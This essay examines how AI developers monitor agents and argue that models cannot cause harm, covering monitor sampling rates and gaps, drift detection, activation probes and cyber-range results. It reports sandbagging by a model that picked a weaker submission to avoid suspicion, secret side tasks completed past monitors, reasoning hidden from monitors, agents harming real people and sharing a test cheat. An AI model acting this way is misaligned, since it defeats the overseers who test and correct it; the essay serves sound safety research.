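Anthropic's main monitoring system for internal use reviews transcripts after the fact. One set of monitors reads only the model's output, including its reasoning, and another also reads the prompt. The table gives the sampling rates from the company's August risk report, as reproduced in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

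| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

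An agent's session usually contains many actions, so the share of sessions these samples reach is higher than the percentages. ai.rud.is reports that about half of the tokens from agent software pass through the fuller monitor at some point. Anthropic acknowledges that the monitoring misses some agent use and that it can be switched off in simple ways, but withholds the details from the public version.

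People see very little of this traffic. According to Anthropic's April figures, the fuller monitor flagged about 1% of what it read, and a second stage discarded 95% of the flags. That would leave 500 flagged exchanges per million, but the system showed a researcher only around 30 summaries a week. When Anthropic inserted five transcripts from a practice attack into a day's traffic, the second stage let four through. But it filtered out two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted computing jobs in bulk, probably because it focused on the most dangerous pathways. It could also miss a coding agent that had merely stopped asking before it deleted things.

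Anthropic's monitoring covered much less of its evaluations, where its hacking incidents took place. It says it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. By the end of August it had extended its review to most other internal use of frontier agents. It had also installed a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

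Anthropic runs real-time classifiers on external use of its released models to block prohibited hacking work. These guard mainly against people who misuse a model. According to the April update, staff often learn of strange behaviour by the model itself from users, through in-app ratings, emails and social media posts. This works when a chatbot insults people, but a firm using an agent is unlikely to report habits it has not noticed. Even established filters can have gaps for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the lapse lasted eleven months.

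OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents is reportedly more complete. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that less than 0.1% of these agents' traffic escapes monitoring, and that in standard deployments the monitor receives the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. But the model that broke into Hugging Face was not monitored, as Constantin reported, because coverage of coding agents did not extend to that training and evaluation work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists expanded monitoring among the company's later changes to its training infrastructure. For Astra's deployment outside the company, OpenAI promised additional monitoring of the model's reasoning, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* calls this statement vague.

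That reasoning has also become less dependable. In its tests, OpenAI found that monitors were substantially less able to use Astra's written reasoning than that of earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that such models could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions. The finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors, and OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

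### An instrument for detecting drift

Monitoring for flagrant acts may miss a model that becomes slightly more self-serving across thousands of ordinary sessions. Detecting a change like that requires measuring the same tendency before and after, and knowing how much the measurement varies by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a method for this. It uses set questions instead of live traffic, so it is closer to a repeated test than to the monitoring companies do. However, an operator could run it regularly on a copy of a deployed system.

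Thirty of the questions ask whether the model would turn down resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task needs, and another thirty ask whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these sixty comes in six wordings. The other 35 are harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model labels every answer as aligned or not, and drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

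To estimate the noise, Kaplan put every question to each version of a model twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, so any measured difference is due to chance. On the self-interest questions, the measured difference was typically about 3 percentage points. Across 40 versions, the 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero twice, as expected. When the labelling model scored 600 answers again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The labelling model accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better labelling model.

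The smallest drift the method detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. That was about 3 points for a model that gave aligned answers 95% of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 points for models with more varied answers. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the detectable drift requires four times as many questions.

The comparison with an earlier version also reduces the need for a judge more capable than the model. Suppose that a fraction a of the model's answers are aligned, and that the judge labels a fraction s of the aligned answers and f of the misaligned ones as aligned. The measured rate is f + (s − f)a. If a changes from a₁ to a₂ while the judge stays the same, the measured drift is

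(s − f)(a₂ − a₁)

A lenient judge therefore reports no drift when none has happened. With s at 95% and f at 15%, a real fall from 90% to 70% would appear as a fall from 87% to 71%, so the judge's errors shrink the measured drift from 20 points to 16 but do not hide it. Such biases cancel entirely only when nothing has changed, so Kaplan's description of them as cancelling is slightly too strong. The reasoning also fails if an update alters the model's style in a way that changes the judge's error rates.

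### What harmful training changed

Kaplan produced drift on purpose by fine-tuning two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions, some with subtly harmful answers and the rest with correct ones. He compared each result with the same model trained only on correct answers, to separate the effect of harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself. Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, so he tested it with reasoning on and off. The table shows the percentage-point change in aligned answers to the self-interest questions. Its last row shows the shift in Qwen's internal state, as a share of the shift after training on only harmful answers.

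| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen, internal power-seeking measure | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until harmful answers made up 90% of its training data. The same weights gave far fewer aligned answers with reasoning off. When harmful answers made up 75% of the training data, a few hundred tokens of reasoning removed most of the drift. Even meaningless filler seemed to remove some, though Kaplan treats that result as uncertain. Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in under 2% of replies, so the model did not appear to be planning harm in its reasoning and then answering politely. An operator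 who shortens reasoning to save money could therefore expose a tendency that tests with full reasoning had not revealed.

A single overall score would not have revealed the change either. In a preliminary run on seven tendencies, fully harmful training lowered aligned answers by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on accepting oversight, but the combined score fell by only 2.6 points, well within the margin of error. If all seven counted equally and the other five had stayed the same, the average would have fallen by about 5 points, still too little to distinguish from noise in that run.

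Kaplan also tested a change that needs no training. He put 100 harmful medical exchanges into the context of the original Qwen, as if the model had written the answers itself. With reasoning on, its self-interest score stayed within a point of its score after correct examples, and it gave no harmful medical answers. But it often reasoned until it ran out of tokens, and left 55 of 790 questions unanswered, compared with none after correct examples. This is some evidence that trained tendencies can withstand a context full of harmful answers, although Kaplan did not repeat the test with reasoning off, the setting that had revealed the other drift.

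### What the instrument cannot detect

The method can find drift only in tendencies that its questions cover, and only if the changed behaviour is fairly common. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version, so a coding agent that sabotages one task in 10,000 would look unchanged. The method also relies on a model's answers about what it would do, and an agent with tools may act differently. Kaplan cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which further safety training made a model look aligned in chat while it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

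A model could also recognise the questions as a test. Two judges rated how test-like the questions looked, with an average score of 6 out of 7. The questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others. This is reassuring about accidental drift, but not about a model that hides its drift on purpose.

The same unmodified model's scores differed by up to about 3 points between servers, which is as large as the smallest drift the method can detect. An operator comparing a March score with a September score should therefore rerun the March version alongside the September version, which is impossible if the provider has withdrawn the earlier one.

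### Conduct and values

A monitor records behaviour, and different values can produce the same behaviour. One coding agent may ask before deleting files because it gives weight to the user's wishes, and another because a filter has blocked every deletion it tried without asking. Their logs would differ only in the second agent's blocked attempts.

Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, compare this with measuring human traits, where a test score is only evidence of an underlying trait. They argue that a system's tendencies become visible when someone varies its circumstances systematically, for example by including users who are confident but wrong, or pressure to answer despite uncertainty. Deployment varies circumstances a great deal, but not systematically. Monitoring might show that the coding agent deletes more files on Fridays, but not whether the day, the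 engineer or the notes are responsible. Replaying those sessions with one thing changed at a time could separate the causes, so monitoring is most useful for finding sessions to replay.

People who monitor a model's behaviour often draw conclusions about its goals too, as OpenAI's experience illustrates. In the online discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents*, a reply written from the monitoring team's point of view describes the main misalignment it sees as an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to. Another reply says the models' goals seem myopic, meaning limited to the current task. That is a reasonable interpretation of many ordinary sessions. But a model with longer-range goals and no good opportunity to pursue them might behave in much the same way, so the inference is stronger for common situations than for rare ones.

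The value of a clean record also depends on how reliably the monitor catches bad acts. If it would catch each one with independent probability c, the rule of three's upper limit after n sessions without a catch rises from 3/n to about 3/(cn). After a million clean sessions with c at 25%, the true rate could still be as high as 12 in a million, compared with 3 in a million under perfect monitoring. The record sets no limit on the rate of acts that the monitor cannot recognise.

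Developers can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence by training on it. Baker and colleagues penalised a model whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its reasoning, and the model learned to keep misbehaving without revealing it there. Anthropic tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning for this reason, but found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its training runs.

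### Monitoring internal states

Reading a model's internal activity might give a warning before its behaviour changes. For the last row of the drift table, Kaplan used a method by Nghiem and colleagues. The method compares the model's activations when its responses show a trait, such as power-seeking, with its activations when its responses do not show it. The difference gives a direction in the model's internal space, and the method measures how far an updated model has moved in that direction.

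On Qwen, the measure moved well before the answers given with reasoning on. At 75% harmful training, it had covered 71% of the distance, while those answers showed no detectable drift. An evaluator who relied on them would have passed a model that had already changed a great deal. But the same questions also revealed the drift when reasoning was off, so the measure's advantage over behavioural testing is smaller than this result suggests. Nghiem and colleagues found that their measure detects significant change at about the same point in training as responses become measurably misaligned.

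False alarms are a serious problem. Training on correct medical advice alone shifted the power-seeking measure, although the model's answers became no less aligned. This shift was about twice the further shift caused by harmful content, so an alarm set to detect the harmful shift would have gone off for a harmless update. Two training runs on the same data also gave readings that differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. Kaplan recommends comparing each update with a similar one on harmless data. For a coding agent with frozen weights, the equivalent might be to compare it with a copy given equally long but harmless notes, which he did not try.

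Researchers have less experience with real misconduct. Anthropic searched Mythos 5 for unstated doubts after the fact, with full access to the model and a known transcript, and the results were inconclusive. A continuous monitor would have to pick out signs of such doubts from ordinary traffic, and only someone with access to the model's internals could run it. The software firm that uses the coding agent through the developer's servers can read the agent's notes and commands, but not its activations.

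## Arguing that the system cannot cause the harm

A software firm that cannot read its agent's activations may still be able to show that the agent lacks the skill to cause a particular harm. For example, the firm might worry that its coding agent could break into a power company's control systems. If the agent would fail however hard it tried, the firm does not need to know how months of notes and messages have affected its goals. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case of this kind.

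### Why a value shift leaves the argument standing

A system deliberately causes a harm only if it attempts the harm and succeeds:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

An alignment argument is meant to keep the first factor small, so it fails if the system's values change for the worse after the tests. An inability argument is meant to keep the second factor below the threshold ε even for a system with the worst possible goals. If it succeeds, the product stays below ε even if the first factor rises to 1, so the bound does not depend on r, the chance that a system acquires dangerous values after release.

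The second factor has to cover every attempt made while the certificate is valid. An agent with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. So showing that a system usually fails is not enough if nobody would stop it from trying again.

The argument also doesn't work for many harms. The coding agent, for example, can delete a customer's records, because deleting files is part of its job. The argument suits harms that require much more skill than the system's ordinary work.

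### From a risk model to a test result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed public template. It covers cyberattacks and breaks the broad claim that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk into narrower claims, each specific enough to support with evidence.

The developer first divides attacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. Only the easiest of these need to be examined, since a system that cannot help with them is unlikely to help with harder ones.

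Goemans and colleagues work through one branch, in which the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer claims that the system cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, someone with one to three years of professional experience.

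Nobody can test that claim on a real power station, so the second step uses proxy tasks instead. These are two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one on finding vulnerabilities and one on exploiting them. In the first set, the system might have to identify which file contains a flaw and then which lines of code are responsible. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises using only internet search.

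In the third step, evaluators choose how to run the exercises. The system may work alone, get occasional hints from a person, or assist human volunteers in an experiment. The branch ends in a claim that a test can settle, for example that the system did not score above the apprentice baseline.

| Step | Claim in the worked branch | Evidence | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk model | This is one of the easiest routes to serious harm | Risk analysis, outside experts | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
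| Proxy tasks | A system below the apprentice baseline gives a non-expert no dangerous help | Trials with people, expert opinion | Evaluators may choose tasks the system does badly |
| Test set-up | The chosen tests cover the ways an attacker would use the system | Expert opinion | An attacker may use the system differently |
| Result | The system scores below the baseline at its full ability | Scores, transcripts, independent review | Evaluators may not have brought out its full ability |

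Novel attacks do not fit this scheme, because nobody can test for a method that nobody has thought of. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. Even a template for arguing inability therefore depends partly on monitoring. The emergency plan would not work for an open-weight model, because people will already have copies.

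Goemans and colleagues also avoid a numerical risk threshold in their template, because it would suggest more precision than current methods allow. They treat each claim as either true or false. But small doubts about individual claims add up. If a branch depended on ten independent claims, and the developer was 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten were true would be only about 60%.

The part of the argument that Goemans and colleagues work out in detail covers people who misuse a system. A value shift would make the system itself the attacker, and they leave most of that case to later research. To cover it, tests of the coding agent would have to let it work alone with every tool it has at the firm. The pass mark would have to be based on what an attack on the power company requires, which may be more or less than an apprentice can do.

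### Whether tests bring out a system's full ability

To argue that a system cannot cause a harm, evaluators need an upper limit on what it can do, but a test directly establishes only a lower limit. A system that fails a task may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools.

Goemans and colleagues use "prosaic underelicitation" to mean the evaluators' own failure to bring out a model's full capabilities. If the attacker is sophisticated, they want evaluators to match the best known methods by refining prompts, adding tools such as a web browser, building scaffolds and fine-tuning the model on relevant examples. Evaluators should continue until further effort brings little improvement. Some attackers may still do better. For example, a government with a private database of software flaws could train a model on examples that the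 evaluators have never seen.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) illustrates how much test conditions can matter. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls, where a model must obtain an administrator's password hash. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that its median run took 42.6 hours. If the evaluators had stopped each run after a day, they would have recorded more failures than successes.

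A small number of failed runs is also weak evidence that a system can't do something. After 12 failures in a row, a success rate of up to 22% per run can't be ruled out at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429 per solution, so many criminals could afford ten attempts at a similar price.

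Realistic tests can be dangerous. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation because an attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. This was safer, but a model that fails such a test might succeed if it could look things up online.

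A refusal can look like a lack of ability too. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that developers usually train models not to manipulate people, so evaluators may have to undo some of that training before they can measure the skill. Otherwise, a low score reflects the model's values. After a value shift, the same model might stop refusing and show a skill it already had.

Some safety-case schemes do not clearly separate inability from refusal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists trained refusal as an example of a system not being capable of serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Refusal cannot support a claim that strong, because training or context can remove it. Evaluators can guard against this mistake by testing a version that refuses less. For Zero Energy, UK AISI used models with their cyber safeguards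 disabled.

### When a model underperforms on purpose

A model might also deliberately hide its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. An agent that wanted to attack a power company later would have a reason to do badly on hacking tests now. Evaluators who argue from inability therefore have to rule out a model whose values lead it to fail on purpose, even though the argument was supposed to work without any claim about values.

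Only the values a model has during a test can lead it to distort the result. If those values are good and the model does its best, a value shift in the third month cannot make the earlier score wrong. The argument therefore depends on q, the chance that a model that passed had dangerous values at release, but still not on r. If q is 5%, and such a model would have a 10% chance of fooling the ability tests by deliberately underperforming, this will mislead the evaluators in 0.5% of cases.

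Retesting makes r matter again, because if the coding agent's values have shifted by its sixth month, it may underperform on an ability test given then. The evaluator could give a copy the agent's tools and files without the suspect notes, but would have to know which notes were suspect.

Fine-tuning is the main check for sandbagging. Evaluators train a copy of the model on correct solutions to similar tasks, which pushes it towards solving them whether or not it had been holding back. A large, sudden improvement suggests a hidden ability. Goemans and colleagues note that the method can fail if the example solutions do not suit the model, or if what it learns does not carry over to new tasks. In 2024 they thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, and they described it as hypothetical.

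By April 2026, Anthropic had seen a small case of sandbagging. In a test of AI research skill, Claude Mythos Preview had several submissions with unfairly good scores and deliberately chose a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. Anthropic still thinks sandbagging is relatively unlikely to have distorted its tests of covert ability, but does not rule it out.

This argument depends heavily on tests such as SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When earlier Claude models reasoned at length, they almost never managed it, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of cases. When researchers told Mythos Preview to act only if confident, it attempted a single task and succeeded about 35% of the time. In another test, an investigating model tried to extract a password over a long conversation, and none of the recent Claude models could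 reliably keep it secret.

Anthropic did not fine-tune Mythos Preview for these tasks. Training it to get past a monitor could teach it to hide its reasoning better than it otherwise would, so the score would overstate its ability. Anthropic instead optimised the prompts and tested a version that refused fewer harmful requests, and neither change significantly increased the model's success at stealth. Anthropic also argues that scores on the side tasks rose plausibly from one generation to the next, and that Mythos Preview could not have deliberately matched that trend without showing some sign of it in its reasoning. The password test and a test of acting at a very low, controlled rate are less reassuring, since the older Claude Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview on both. Anthropic found this surprising, but after reading transcripts it thought deliberate failure unlikely.

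### Ability gained after release

A frozen model can become more dangerous even if its values don't change. A user may connect it to better tools, fine-tune it, give it a memory or run many copies that cooperate. A developer can account for these changes only by specifying what the certificate covers.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that the model could not cause severe harm through scheming. Barrett and colleagues examined this claim over three months and could not tell whether it covered only the language model or also its scaffold, long-term memory and tools (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which develops a later version of the case, lists an open doubt, rated "High", that tools, memory and accumulated context might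 add a stealth ability that the tested model lacked.

Memory and cooperation matter especially because they let a system learn from failure. Anthropic believes Mythos Preview may be able to do every task in its six risk pathways if given enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. The company therefore relies on the narrower claim that the model could not reliably do these things in secret at the first attempt.

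An agent that keeps notes between sessions could record which commands a filter blocked and avoid them next time. Similarly, if many instances each have a small chance of finding a way past a control, and any that succeeds shares it with the others, all of them may soon have the method. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had shared a cheat for their test in much this way. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would reveal little about what such a group can do.

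A developer can reduce this gap by testing the strongest combination it will allow, with a full memory, the widest permissions and as many cooperating copies as users can run. The certificate would lapse if anyone went beyond it. This works for a service the developer operates, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot stop others from adding to it.

### How the two arguments expire

An argument that a system cannot cause a harm eventually stops being true because developers are trying to make their systems more capable. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful, so developers will weaken the safety case as they improve the product. By contrast, developers try to prevent harmful value shifts, but they may get less warning of these than of new capabilities.

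The usual protection against growing ability is a safety margin. Suppose that ability doubles every d months, and that the dangerous level is M times the level measured in the test. The argument should last about

d × log₂(M)

months. With a doubling time of four months and a dangerous level four times the measured one, that is eight months. Google DeepMind used a margin of this kind for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Barrett and colleagues describe alert thresholds set low enough that, if a model stays below one, the company assumes that models developed before the next scheduled test will also stay below the dangerous level. They criticise the safety case itself for not explaining what would make it invalid.

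UK AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* recommends placing less confidence in an inability argument as the system's scores approach the threshold, because errors in the tests or in the threshold itself then matter more.

A margin is much harder to define for values. An agent that always asks before deleting files may never ask again after writing a single note, and its scores the day before could be the same as at release. Gradual drift gives some warning, so a margin could help there, but nobody knows what quantity to measure for a sharp shift.

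But a system's abilities can also grow suddenly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its cybersecurity range, Zero Energy. The institute spent five months building the range, and models solved it the first time it was used. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 outran the institute's forecasts even though the institute kept raising them. A safety margin based on the earlier trend would have been too small.

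Part of the jump may come from how evaluators score the test. If an attack takes 20 steps in a row, a model that completes each step 80% of the time will finish about 1% of its attempts, while one that completes each step 99% of the time will finish about 82%. Steady improvement at each step can therefore produce a sudden jump in the final score. Evaluators who record how far each attempt gets should have more warning than those who record only whether it succeeds.

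The jump also came with a new model, which developers can test before release, and the evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol remains valid for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same tools. A value shift, by contrast, can happen to a frozen model halfway through its deployment, when no test is due. Automatic model replacement by the firm's software is the greater danger to an inability argument. If the coding agent moved overnight from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, a claim that it could not break into a hardened network would immediately become doubtful.

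### Where inability still holds in late 2026

Developers of the most capable models can no longer rely solely on the argument that their systems are unable to cause harm by hacking. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical cyber level of its framework in September 2026, and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports the same classification for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Results that UK AISI published on 1 December support that classification. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the Zero Energy test, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168.

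The models received an objective and no hints. They started on a machine with network access but no login credentials, and had to reach a research network that was separate from the corporate and management networks. The designers had not planted any route to the goal. UK AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

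Help Net Security also lists conditions that made the task easier. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, one of Windows' main credential protections was off, and the security patches dated from before September. No human or AI defenders were watching. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But this lack of evidence is much weaker than evidence that models are unable to do so. To argue that they are unable, a developer would have to run the test with defenders present and see the models fail.

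A firm could still argue that an agent running on a small, less capable model cannot break into a hardened network. That argument may not hold for long for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy technology chief, expects them to reach this level of hacking ability during 2027, according to Diario TI.

Anthropic cannot rely on limited access or a general lack of skill to rule out any of Mythos Preview's pathways to sabotage inside an AI company, so the argument that the system cannot cause the harm has narrowed to claims about stealth. Google DeepMind also relies on stealth in its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that severe harm would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness, and that the model lacks at least one of them.

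Barrett and colleagues challenge both parts. They found that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performs poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in deployment. They also give examples of great damage done without stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. These accidents do not prove that a hostile agent could do the same on purpose, but they make it doubtful that ordinary oversight would stop every agent that is not an expert at deception.

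Biological and chemical weapons need separate treatment because a person asking for help and a model acting by itself face different obstacles. Anthropic filters requests about biological weapons, which it would have little reason to do if it were sure its models could not help. A model with bad goals would need someone to do the laboratory work, so an inability argument might include the claim that the model could not persuade or deceive people into doing it.

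*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* describes two ways to support the claim that a model cannot manipulate people. Evaluators can measure manipulation in experiments with human participants, or show that the model lacks something manipulation requires, such as strategic planning or an understanding of what people believe. The second method is cheaper, but it will fail sooner if developers keep improving their models' planning for ordinary work.

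| Harm | Strength of the inability argument in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Breaking into a weakly defended network | Gone for the leading models; Mythos Preview completed such a simulation in April |
| Breaking into a hardened network with no defenders watching | Gone for both Astra models in simulation; GPT-5.6 Sol failed |
| Evading a capable security team | Untested on Zero Energy |
| Covert sabotage inside an AI company | Partial; it depends on poor stealth and reliability |
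| Making a biological weapon without human help | Plausible, but the model might recruit people |

Restricting access falls between showing that a system is unable to do harm and trusting it not to. The developer accepts that the system has the skill but withholds the permissions, tools or users it would need. OpenAI has done this for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, the company says the public version has stricter limits and users need separate verification for the cyber functions. The restriction also delays honest security staff who want to find flaws in their own networks.

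Removing a dangerous permission causes the least inconvenience when few users need it, and more when it is what makes the system useful. The firm could stop its coding agent from deleting files, for example, but an engineer would then have to delete them. Where the harm is irreversible, a restriction may be worth a great deal of inconvenience.

### Inability premises inside alignment cases

Arguments that a system would not attempt a harm often depend on claims about what it cannot do. For example, Anthropic's verdict on Mythos Preview's values depends partly on the model being bad at keeping secrets. The evidence for that includes its modest scores on SHADE-Arena and the password test.

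The pathway on deliberate underperformance in safety research is a clearer example. Anthropic lists the model's likely lack of propensity to do this as a moderate reason for reassurance. It reasons in part that a model with this propensity would have to succeed covertly at a very high rate to avoid detection during pilot use, and that Mythos Preview is very probably not that reliable even on simple tasks. The same record would therefore give less reassurance about a more capable model with the same values.

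The claim that misalignment would not spread unnoticed has a similar basis. Anthropic considers whether instances might use outside channels to plan ways around its internal monitoring, and judges that this would take more care and strategic skill than Mythos Preview usually displays. Redwood Research's estimate that current models pose a low risk also depends on those models being poor planners. If models get better at planning, both judgements will need revision even if the models' values have not changed.

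Ordinary safety scores can hide the same dependence. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examines agents that operate a phone and separates cases where they act safely, act unsafely, or do nothing useful. When the researchers removed the screenshots that the agents rely on, unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1% of cases, but failures to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. Among the remaining cases, the unsafe share fell only from about 20% to about 18%. Counting only unsafe actions would therefore have made the agents look much safer without screenshots.

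Conversely, a more capable agent would look less safe even if its tendencies had not changed. If an agent learned to act usefully in every case and was still unsafe in 20% of them, its rate of unsafe actions would rise from 13% to 20%. Reporting safety only for the cases where the agent acts would avoid both mistakes, though the cases a weak agent can handle may be easier than the rest.

Developers who move on from inability arguments seldom drop them completely. UK AISI expects later safety cases to keep some claims about inability. For example, a case that mainly argues that safeguards prevent human misuse might also claim that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* says that many of the doubts it lists would defeat an inability argument on its own. They matter less in the paper's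 own safety case, which relies mainly on control, and the paper says there is good reason to remove the inability branch altogether.

The two kinds of argument can also become circular. A developer may trust a model's low scores on deception tests because it believes the model has no wish to underperform, and believe this because the low scores suggest that the model couldn't hide such a wish. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by using evidence that a model would have less reason to distort. For example, it replaced a model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model did just as well, which suggests that the original wording had not carried hidden information. Developers could also label every premise in an alignment case that relies on the model being unable to do something, and set a test score at which that premise no longer holds. If a model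 reached that score on a stealth test, they would then reopen the case for its values, even if the latest alignment assessment had found nothing wrong.
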